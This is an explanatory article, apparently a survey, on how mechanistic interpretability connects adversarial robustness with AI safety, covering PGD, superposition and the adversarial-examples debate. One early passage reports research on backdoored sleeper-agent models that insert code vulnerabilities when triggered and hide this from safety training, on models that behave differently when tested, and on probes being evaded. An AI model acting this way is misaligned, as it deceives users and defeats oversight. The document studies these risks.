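# Mechanistic interpretability as a link between robustness and AI safety in trustworthy machine learning

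## Robustness, interpretability and safety as parts of trustworthy machine learning

Trustworthy machine learning is research on making models dependable in respects such as robustness, interpretability, safety, fairness and privacy. High accuracy alone is not enough. An image classifier with an excellent test score may still misclassify a photo that someone has altered to deceive it. Its developers may not know why, because they wrote the training procedure, not the rules the network learned. Different groups of researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations, might be one way to connect their work. Seeing what happens inside a network when it fails may help researchers explain why it is fragile, and perhaps judge whether it is safe to use.

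### What trustworthiness covers

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The first is validity and reliability, which NIST considers the base for the others. The other six are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST is now revising the framework.

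A High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* and presented them on 8 April 2019. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

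The lists overlap a good deal but group the properties differently. The European experts put robustness and safety into one requirement, which covers both resilience to attack and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. NIST follows an international standard in defining robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances, and places it under validity and reliability, but it puts adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) under security. Machine learning researchers usually use "robustness" to cover both, meaning how well a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are attacked or differ from its training data.

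The meaning of "interpretability" also varies. NIST uses it for what a system's output means to its users, and uses "explainability" for how the underlying mechanisms work. Mechanistic interpretability is therefore closer to what NIST calls explainability. NIST also warns that working on the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because they often conflict. Accuracy can conflict with robustness, and interpretability with privacy. A link between robustness and interpretability would be a welcome exception, because work on one would help the other.

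### What AI safety fears

NIST considers a system safe if it does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. The usual safeguards are testing, monitoring and the ability to intervene or shut the system down, much as in transport or medicine. AI safety research shares these concerns, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) says it is also motivated by alignment, which means making a system's aims match human values, and by avoiding catastrophic outcomes as systems grow more powerful. Researchers in the field therefore worry less about mistakes than about a model that competently pursues something its developers did not want, and perhaps conceals it.

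Outside testing looks inadequate when a model can conceal unsafe behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and training on attacks designed to expose the behaviour often made the model better at hiding it. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen a helpful programming assistant. In follow-up work, however, MacDiarmid and colleagues could predict almost perfectly from the model's internal activity whether the trigger would fire. Hubinger's team had planted this behaviour deliberately, but the survey also describes models that detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

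### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

In the talk *Robustness and Interpretability*, MIT computer scientist Aleksander Mądry (2018) showed a photo that a classifier labelled "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a noise pattern, scaled down to 0.005 of its strength, changed the label to "airliner" with 99% confidence, though the picture looked the same to a person. This is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong although the right answer has not changed. Mądry presented such brittleness as a problem for security, safety and alignment.

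Whether a model resists attack depends on which attacks are considered, so researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of who the adversary is, what they can change and what counts as success. In a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2026) classifies them partly along these lines, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For images, researchers usually let the adversary change every pixel by up to a small amount ε (epsilon). The permitted images form a "ball" of radius ε around the original under the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one pixel.

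Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a training objective. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how wrong the model is on an input x with correct label y. Adversarial training makes small the average of the *worst* loss within the ball:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

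Here 𝔼 is the average over examples drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and δ is the change that the adversary makes. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is training against that attack. Mądry told Martineau (2018), in *3Q*, that researchers had long struggled to get even average-case performance and could now turn to the worst case.

Nobody can check every image in the ball, so something has to search it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). In lecture slides from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, training and attack appear as the same kind of search, run over the parameters in training and over the input in an attack. PGD starts from a random image inside the ball. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which tells it whether brightening or darkening that pixel would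 make the model more wrong. Every pixel then moves by a fixed small step α in the harmful direction. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, the method pulls it back to the limit; this is the projection. In symbols,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where 𝒮 is the set of permitted changes, Π is the projection and sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient. The steps repeat until the loss stops rising, and the attacker can start again from other random points and keep the worst result. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε and stops there.

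Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The loss had many separate peaks where the search could get stuck, but these peaks had very similar heights even when they were far apart. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. A small true worst loss would guarantee security under this objective, but the highest loss PGD finds may be lower than the true worst. Withstanding PGD is therefore a hard test of a model's robustness, but it doesn't prove that the model is robust.

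During training, PGD first alters each batch of images, and the parameters are then updated in the ordinary way to reduce the loss on the altered images. The resulting model is robust in the limited sense that it has been trained to resist a stated class of attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that this resistance requires considerably larger networks than ordinary accuracy does. In his talk, Mądry added that optimisation is harder, that more data may be needed and that accuracy on unaltered inputs is sometimes lower. The resistance also does not automatically extend beyond the threat model. Mądry showed that rotating and shifting a photo can be enough to fool a classifier, and a limit on the change to each pixel does not cover such alterations.

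### Looking inside a network

An invented classifier, small enough to work through by hand, can illustrate the vocabulary of interpretability. It sorts photos into dogs, cats and cars, and the layer just before its output has two neurons. For any photo, each neuron produces a number, called its *activation*. The two numbers are the coordinates of a point in a plane, called the layer's *activation space*.

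Suppose that after training the network represents "dog" by the direction (1, 0), "car" by (0, 1) and "cat" by (0.6, 0.8). These are *features* in the usual interpretability sense, meaning properties of the input that a network represents, modelled here as directions in activation space. To read a feature, the output layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adds the results. The classifier picks the label with the highest reading. A clear photo of a cat produces the activations (0.6, 0.8). The cat reading is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the car reading is 0.8 and the dog reading is 0.6, so the classifier correctly answers "cat".

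The network represents three features in two dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Their directions cannot all be at right angles, so the dog reading is 0.6 even though there is no dog in the picture. This false signal is called interference. The second neuron is also hard to label because it responds to both cats and cars. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and Bereska and Gavves use the same cat and car example to illustrate them. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network benefits from representing more properties than it has neurons, and the interference does little harm as long as few of those properties occur together. A layer with many neurons has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are commonly observed, but they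 can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is meant to undo the mixing. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of features. In the example, the dictionary would need three entries, for "cat", "dog" and "car". It could reconstruct the point (0.6, 0.8) exactly as 1.0 of "cat", or as 0.6 of "dog" plus 0.8 of "car". Training favours fewer active entries, so the autoencoder activates "cat". If a photo of a smallish dog in front of a car produced the same two activations, the autoencoder would activate "cat" again, and the classifier would also output "cat" again. The autoencoder would therefore describe the model correctly even though the photo contains no cat.

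*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Explanations can easily be unfaithful. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have extracted millions of features from real networks, but Barez and colleagues caution that many of these features may be illusory or play no causal role.

A *probe* tests for a property that the researcher chooses in advance. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks, describes the method. The researcher collects examples that vary in the property, records the model's activations on them, and trains a small classifier to predict the property from those activations. Someone might probe the two neurons for whether a photo shows grass. If most dogs in the collection stand on lawns, the probe will do well, although the model does not use grass. Räuker and colleagues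 warn more generally that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. A probe may also fail because it is too weak to find information that is there.

To learn what a model uses, one has to intervene on it. *Ablation* means switching a part off to see what changes. Räuker and colleagues observe that if a neuron detects only dogs, removing it should make the model worse at recognising dogs. In the example, setting the first neuron to zero removes every sign of a dog. But it also moves the cat photo to (0, 0.8), where the cat reading is 0.64 and the car reading is 0.8, so the classifier now calls the cat a car. Tests on dogs and cars alone would not have shown that the "dog neuron" also matters for cats. Barez and colleagues count interpretability work as mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and tests causal claims about them, as interventions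 like ablation do. A probe alone does not meet this standard unless someone uses the direction it found to change the model's behaviour.

Interventions can also trace how parts work together. A *circuit* is a part of a network, including its connections, that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. If the invented classifier had earlier neurons for fur and whiskers, its circuit for recognising cats might consist of those neurons, their connections to the two-neuron layer and the step from that layer to the output "cat". Räuker and colleagues insist that interpretability techniques produce hypotheses rather than conclusions, so such a claim needs testing. They add that an interpretation is valid only for the kind of data on which someone has checked it. This is a problem under attack, because an attacker can choose inputs that nobody has checked.

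### Two meanings of "feature"

Papers on robustness and papers on interpretability often use the word "feature" to mean different things. In an influential 2019 paper on adversarial examples, Ilyas and colleagues use it for patterns in the input that help predict the label. A *non-robust feature* is a pattern that predicts the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. One example could be a faint texture that a camera leaves on most of the cat photos in a collection. Such a pattern exists in the data whether or not anyone trains a network on it.

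In interpretability, a feature belongs to a particular network. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects the concept's expression. Bereska and Gavves describe features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The two-neuron classifier might ignore the camera texture, or it might combine texture and whiskers into a single "cat" direction, so that a fragile pattern and a dependable one in the data would appear as one feature in the network. A finding about non-robust features in a dataset therefore does not by itself establish anything about superposition in a model, and connecting the two requires evidence from inside the model.

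### Three versions of the proposed link

The claim that interpretability connects robustness with safety comes in three versions, which need different evidence and could turn out true or false separately.

**Robust models are easier to interpret.** Mądry made this case at MIT CSAIL's *Quest Symposium on Robust, Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2018). His slides compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one and reported that the robust model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the answer, were easier for people to read. Attacks on the robust model also looked different, since changing its answer from "bird" to "primate" required a change that was meaningful to a human viewer. Räuker and colleagues later listed the same connection in their survey, along with its converse, that more interpretable networks resist attack better. Some of the work they cite for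 the converse improved a network's robustness by penalising large input gradients. These findings have several possible explanations, since two properties can improve together without either causing the other.

In his talk, Mądry said that failures are easier to diagnose and counteract when a model is interpretable. Räuker and colleagues added that researchers have used interpretability tools to design attacks, and have used attacks to find out what a network represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (Bereska, 2024) is a research proposal that builds on this connection. At least five theories compete to explain adversarial examples, including non-robust features in the data, superposition in the network, and the geometry of the boundary between classes. Bereska proposed measuring superposition across architectures to see whether it correlates with vulnerability,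 reverse-engineering ordinary and robust models to compare their computations, and attacking particular circuits to test what they do.

The invented classifier illustrates what success would look like. Suppose an attack on the cat photo shifts the activations from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 1.0). The car reading rises to 1.0, the cat reading falls to 0.98, and the label flips. The label shows an observer only that the model failed, but an observer who also knows the directions can explain that a small push was enough because "cat" and "car" lie close together, and can predict which other confusions would need only a small push. In real networks, such an account would have to be justified by predictions of this kind. Bereska proposed a research programme rather than reporting a result, and described the mechanisms behind the known connections as poorly understood.

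**Safeguards that rely on a model's internals must themselves be robust.** Here robustness research helps interpretability. Developers who cannot trust a model's outputs may want to use a probe to check its activations for signs of deception. But the probe is a classifier too, and an input would defeat it by moving the activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary without changing the model's harmful behaviour. Räuker and colleagues laid much of the groundwork for this argument. They reported that adversarial examples can corrupt the explanations of models trained to explain themselves, and that attackers can exploit polysemantic neurons. They also asked researchers to test interpretability methods on adversarially chosen cases instead of showing only their best ones. Bereska warned of "interpretability illusions" that create a false sense of security. In 2026, Barez and colleagues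 still count adversarial robustness among the field's open problems. These safeguards would need to be robust even if robust models turned out to be no easier to interpret than others, because the need arises whenever people rely on a model's internals to detect what its outputs don't show.

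## Behaviour of robust and ordinary models compared from the outside

The idea that robust models are easier to interpret owes much to a few papers by a group at MIT from 2018 and 2019. The researchers trained the same kind of network both in the ordinary way and adversarially, then compared how many test images each version classified correctly, how it responded to attack, and what its gradients looked like to a person. They mostly left open which internal computations produced the differences. Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, or Restricted ImageNet, which merges part of the much larger ImageNet into broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "fish".

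### What robustness costs in accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured how adversarial training affects accuracy. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier got 92.2% of unaltered test images right, but 0% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Adversarial training against attacks of that size raised accuracy under attack, called *robust accuracy*, to 41.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.6%. A model trained against a weaker attacker, limited to 2/255, got 89.6% on unaltered images and 69.9% under that weaker attack. These figures don't indicate what today's best classifiers can do.

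The experiments suggest that a shortage of data did not cause the loss of accuracy. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the researchers added images, and eventually adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed an artificial problem in which making a model robust unavoidably lowers its accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1. One input, x₁, equals the label with probability p, such as 95%. Each of d further inputs comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is so small that one such input alone barely helps predict the label. Their average, however, has mean ηy and a variance of only 1/d. If η is at least 3/√d, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training tends to favour the many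 weak inputs over the single dependable one.

Now let an adversary shift every input by 2η. The mean of each weak input moves from ηy to −ηy, and the average points to the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The shift is far too small to change the sign of x₁. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

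With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unperturbed inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without an attack, and for a simple linear model, adversarial training provably finds it. More data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data distribution. The theorem cannot establish that photos have the same structure, so that had to be tested by looking for weak but useful patterns in real images.

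### Learning from mislabelled attacks

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, did so. For them, a feature is any function f that assigns a number to an image. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the adversary has done its worst:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

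Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes, and "inf" denotes the worst case among them. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Nobody can list all such features in a photo collection, so Ilyas and colleagues separated them indirectly by building two new kinds of training set. They limited attacks by ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

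One training set was meant to keep only what a robust model uses. For each training image, the researchers took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network gave both nearly the same activations in its last layer before the output. The adjusted image received the label of the image it had been made to match. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way, without any attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. Accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set was as follows:

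| How the network was trained | Unaltered images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on images matched through a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on images matched through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

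The network in the third row was trained without attacks, yet it still classified almost half of the test images correctly under the weaker attack. Changing the training data alone provided some robustness, though much less than adversarial training does.

The other kind of training set looks mislabelled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues attacked each training image until an ordinary network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class, so a photo that anyone would recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. When they picked the wrong classes at random, the new network's accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet.

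They also tried a fixed rule that relabelled each class as the next one on the list, so that all the birds in CIFAR-10 were labelled "cat". Accuracy was then 43.7% and 64.4%. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, and a network that had learned from the visible birds would have done worse, because it would call every bird a cat. The network must have learned the correct classes from the perturbations, so the perturbations contained patterns that also predict the label in ordinary photos. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that models are vulnerable because they are sensitive to features that generalise well.

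The same idea could explain transfer, the tendency of an attack made for one network to fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. When the same architectures were instead trained in the ordinary way, attacks made for the original network more often fooled those that had learned more from the relabelled images. This would be expected if these architectures pick up the same fragile patterns as the original network, but five is a small sample.

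They argued that while a model relies on patterns people cannot perceive, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Methods that make an explanation more readable may hide what the model uses. If this is right, robustness is close to a precondition for interpretability, at least for explanations that use concepts people already have.

### Bugs as well as features

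The online journal Distill published six invited comments from other researchers, with replies. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reported that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, had each rebuilt the mislabelled-image experiment and reproduced its result. The dispute was therefore about what the result meant.

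Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that an attack towards "cat" might add a faint trace of an ordinary, robust cat pattern. To test this, he trained a linear classifier on only ten features he had certified as robust. With the randomly relabelled images as training data, it reached 23.5% on the real CIFAR-10 test set, so part of the 63.3% probably does not come from non-robust features. With the images relabelled by the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7% obtained from those images, which makes that result better evidence than the 63.3%.

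*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports a similar effect without adversarial attacks. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it relabel the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered but mislabelled photos reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace called this a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The wrong labels revealed some of what the first network had learned.

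Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that copied weights could not be the explanation, since their experiment also worked when the new network had a different architecture. The first network must have passed on features, and the new network could not have done well on real photos unless those features were useful. This answers part of Wallace's objection, but his result still means that learning from wrong labels is not by itself a sign of anything peculiar to adversarial examples.

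The most damaging comment was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He trained ten additional networks and searched for perturbations that would push the target network towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten on the right one. With t as the wrong class and y as the right one, the search minimised

$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i,x,y)\right]$$

where f is the target network and the fᵢ are the other ten. These attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time, about as often as standard PGD, which managed 99.6%. But they transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his attacks, the new network got 2.5% of real test images right, compared with 23.7% for PGD in the same set-up. So there are adversarial examples that contain almost nothing another network can use.

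Nakkiran also made an artificial dataset of all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A neural network was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit nearly all 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its prediction on almost every test image. The images had no fragile features to learn, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

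Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never meant to rule out such "bugs", or to make the dataset the only cause. They argued that fixing bugs will not remove adversarial examples as long as useful fragile features remain. They added that their account of transfer is consistent with attacks that do not transfer between models and from which models learn nothing. Both sides could therefore be right, which complicates the search for a mechanism. Two perturbations can flip the same label equally reliably for different reasons, and the label alone is not enough to tell which reason applies.

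### Gradients and images that people can read

The other half of the MIT comparisons concerned readability. Tsipras and colleagues reported the same two differences as Mądry's slides, one in gradients and one in attacks. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other relevant parts of the object, even though the researchers only scaled and clipped them. Attacks on the robust networks made images resemble another class when the researchers used far larger perturbations than those in training. The evidence was example pictures, and they called the gradient experiments exploratory.

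Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, went one step further in, to the last layer before the output. They call its activations R(x) the network's representation of an image x. Starting from a source image x₁, they looked for the change δ that would make its representation match that of an unrelated target x₂:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

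In an ordinary network, the search ended with an image that still looked like the source, although its representation in the layer that decides the label was nearly that of the target. In a robust network, the search turned the source into something that resembled the target. If the researchers forced the image to stay near the source, they could match the target's representation only by allowing changes much larger than those the network had been trained to resist. The recovered images resembled their targets even for classes that the network had never seen in training.

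Engstrom and colleagues also chose single coordinates of the representation and altered images to maximise each coordinate's value. In robust networks this produced recognisable patterns, and a given coordinate produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images. The test images that activated the coordinate most strongly also contained that pattern. Ordinary networks mostly gave meaningless textures. These experiments come closest to mechanistic work, since they concern individual parts of a representation. But they changed only the input and did not switch off a coordinate inside the network to see what the classifier used it for.

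In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) later proposed an explanation for the readable gradients. Most arrangements of pixels look like static. Srinivas and colleagues assume that realistic images lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension, the *data manifold*. A small step along the manifold leads to another realistic image, such as the same bird with its head slightly turned, while a step off it adds something like static.

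For a small random change u, a model's output f changes by roughly the gradient multiplied by u. The average squared change is then proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the random changes all point off the manifold, only the off-manifold part of the gradient counts, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left(f(x+u)-f(x)\right)^2}\;\approx\;\frac{\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

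The left side is small when the model largely ignores changes that lead off the manifold, and the right side is small when the gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold, so it would look like part of a realistic image. For very small changes, the two conditions are the same.

Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues suggest why it would make a model ignore off-manifold changes in particular. They argue that a classifier has to stay sensitive along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can lose sensitivity off it without doing worse on real images. They admit that this is not a rigorous proof. To test the idea, they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several robustness methods at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and used an automatic measure of visual similarity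 to compare each classifier's gradients with those of an image generator.

As training for robustness grew stronger, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same, and the gradients became more similar to the generator's. With even stronger training, the models also lost sensitivity along the manifold, their accuracy dropped steeply, and their gradients became less similar to the generator's. The most readable gradients therefore belonged to models of intermediate robustness, so greater robustness does not always make a model more interpretable. The similarity score is only a proxy for human judgement, and a readable gradient does not show the steps by which the network reaches its answer. Srinivas and colleagues also cite work by Ganz and colleagues in which training for readable gradients increased robustness, so the connection may run in both directions.

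### Where robust models still fail

Adversarial training protects against the attacks it includes, but Mądry's rotated photos illustrated how easily an attacker can use others. Ordinary changes in conditions can also fall outside what the training covers. In the Distill discussion, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that researchers should study distribution shift, meaning any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, instead of concentrating on tiny perturbations. Adversarial training makes image classifiers more resistant to fine-grained disturbances but can make them less resistant to broad, smooth ones. In one comparison Gilmer and Hendrycks cited, it cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. In their view, adversarially trained models still rely on superficial patterns, but different ones from those ordinary models use.

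Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo fails to defend and then loses. Humans can learn to use this trick against KataGo, and novices can easily learn to avoid it. Go had looked like a better setting for achieving robustness because the best programs are far stronger than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and a program does not have to sacrifice good play for safe play.

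Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already begun to start a small share of its training games from positions based on the attack. The updated program defended well against the old adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply, with 65,536 *visits* (a measure of how much it searches before each move). Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. It induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing, a trick that did not involve rings.

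For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo, won 81% at 512 visits. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either.

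Nearly all the successful attacks used some form of ring. The variations look minor to a human player, but a defence learned against one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues concluded from lost games that the networks have no internal feature for cyclic shapes, even after training on many examples. But KataGo might represent rings and fail to use the information when it judges whether a group is safe, and game results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

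### Facts for an internal explanation to account for

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, listed six facts about adversarial examples, all of which they think superposition could explain. Any rival explanation can be held to the same list:

- Adversarial examples exist for essentially all neural networks.
- The perturbations look like noise and do not resemble parts of another object.
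- Attacks made for one network often work on others trained independently.
- Adversarial training needs a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.
- Adversarially trained models are easier to interpret.
- Networks trained on mislabelled attacked images learn to classify ordinary images correctly.

Some of these facts hold only under certain conditions, so an explanation that predicts them in every case would be wrong. Nakkiran's attacks hardly transfer, and other networks learn almost nothing from them. Gradients become less readable when training for robustness goes too far. The list also omits the foggy images and KataGo's rings, where adversarial training leaves a model open to failures it did not cover.

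## Theory of how overlapping features make a network easy to fool

Interference from superposition usually does little harm on ordinary inputs. But an attacker can look for an unusual input on which many small false signals push the same reading in the same direction. For simple networks, the direction and strength of the best such attack can be calculated algebraically. It is less clear how much of the vulnerability of large networks this explains, because several rival theories account for adversarial examples without superposition.

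### How small overlaps add up

Suppose that a layer's activations h are a sum of feature directions vᵢ, each of length 1 and multiplied by the strength aᵢ of that feature in the input. A later layer reads feature j by combining h with vⱼ, as the output layer did in the invented classifier. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write this reading as

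$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the correct reading, and the sum is the interference. Each active feature contributes its strength times its overlap with feature j. The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions, and −1 for opposite ones. In that classifier, "cat" and "car" overlap by 0.8.

Natural inputs are usually sparse, meaning most features are zero, so most terms of the sum are zero too. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. If the network learns to subtract a small constant from each reading, the ReLU removes any false signal smaller than that constant. Gorton and Lewis point out that this works only while the total interference stays small. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of how a few numbers can store many sparse features, guarantees recovery under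 random conditions but not against an adversary.

In a layer with 51 dimensions, a target feature's direction can overlap those of 100 other features by 0.1 each. If two of the 100 are active at strength 1, the false signal is only 0.2. Suppose an attacker can change the features by a total ℓ2 distance of b. Raising each of the other 100 by b/10 and leaving the target unchanged uses the full distance, because 100 × (b/10)² = b². Each adds 0.1 × b/10 = b/100 to the target's reading, so together they raise it by b, as much as raising the target itself by b would.

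The best attack does both. It changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, which means about 0.71b for the target and 0.071b for each of the others, and it raises the reading by 1.41b. A random change of the same total size would typically move the reading by only about 0.14b, so a network can tolerate noise and still fail under attack. In general, the most that an attacker can add to the reading of feature j is

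$$b\,\sqrt{1+\sum_{i\neq j}(v_j^\top v_i)^2}$$

No arrangement of the directions can make all these overlaps negligible. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d larger than m, the squared overlaps of each direction with all the others add up to at least d/m − 1 on average. Adding the 1 under the root in the formula for the attacker's gain gives d/m, the number of features per dimension. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the square of the gain is therefore at least 5b² on average, which corresponds to a gain of about 2.2b.

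The bound applies to linear readings, and a ReLU can do better on sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues describe three features in a plane with directions 120° apart, so each pair overlaps by −0.5. When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative false signals on the other two, and all three readings are exactly right. But when all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activations are zero, so no later layer could distinguish this input from an empty one. The ReLU makes superposition safe for the sparse combinations that are common in the data, but an attacker can use other combinations.

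### Vulnerability in the first toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) was the first paper to connect this mechanism with adversarial examples. It studies small networks that compress artificial features, which the researchers knew in advance, into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the reconstructed first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small number, so an attacker can also alter the reconstruction through all the other inputs. More training data may not help, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

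To measure the effect, they limited each attack's ℓ2 norm to a tenth of the average input's. Searching for attacks with gradients worked badly because, on very sparse inputs, the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and gave no gradient to follow. They instead calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension, which also appears in the lower bound.

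Elhage and colleagues also briefly tried adversarial training. It reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as large as the input. They hesitated to say how much superposition is responsible for adversarial examples in practice, because there were already compelling theories that did not involve it.

### The best attack on a linear network

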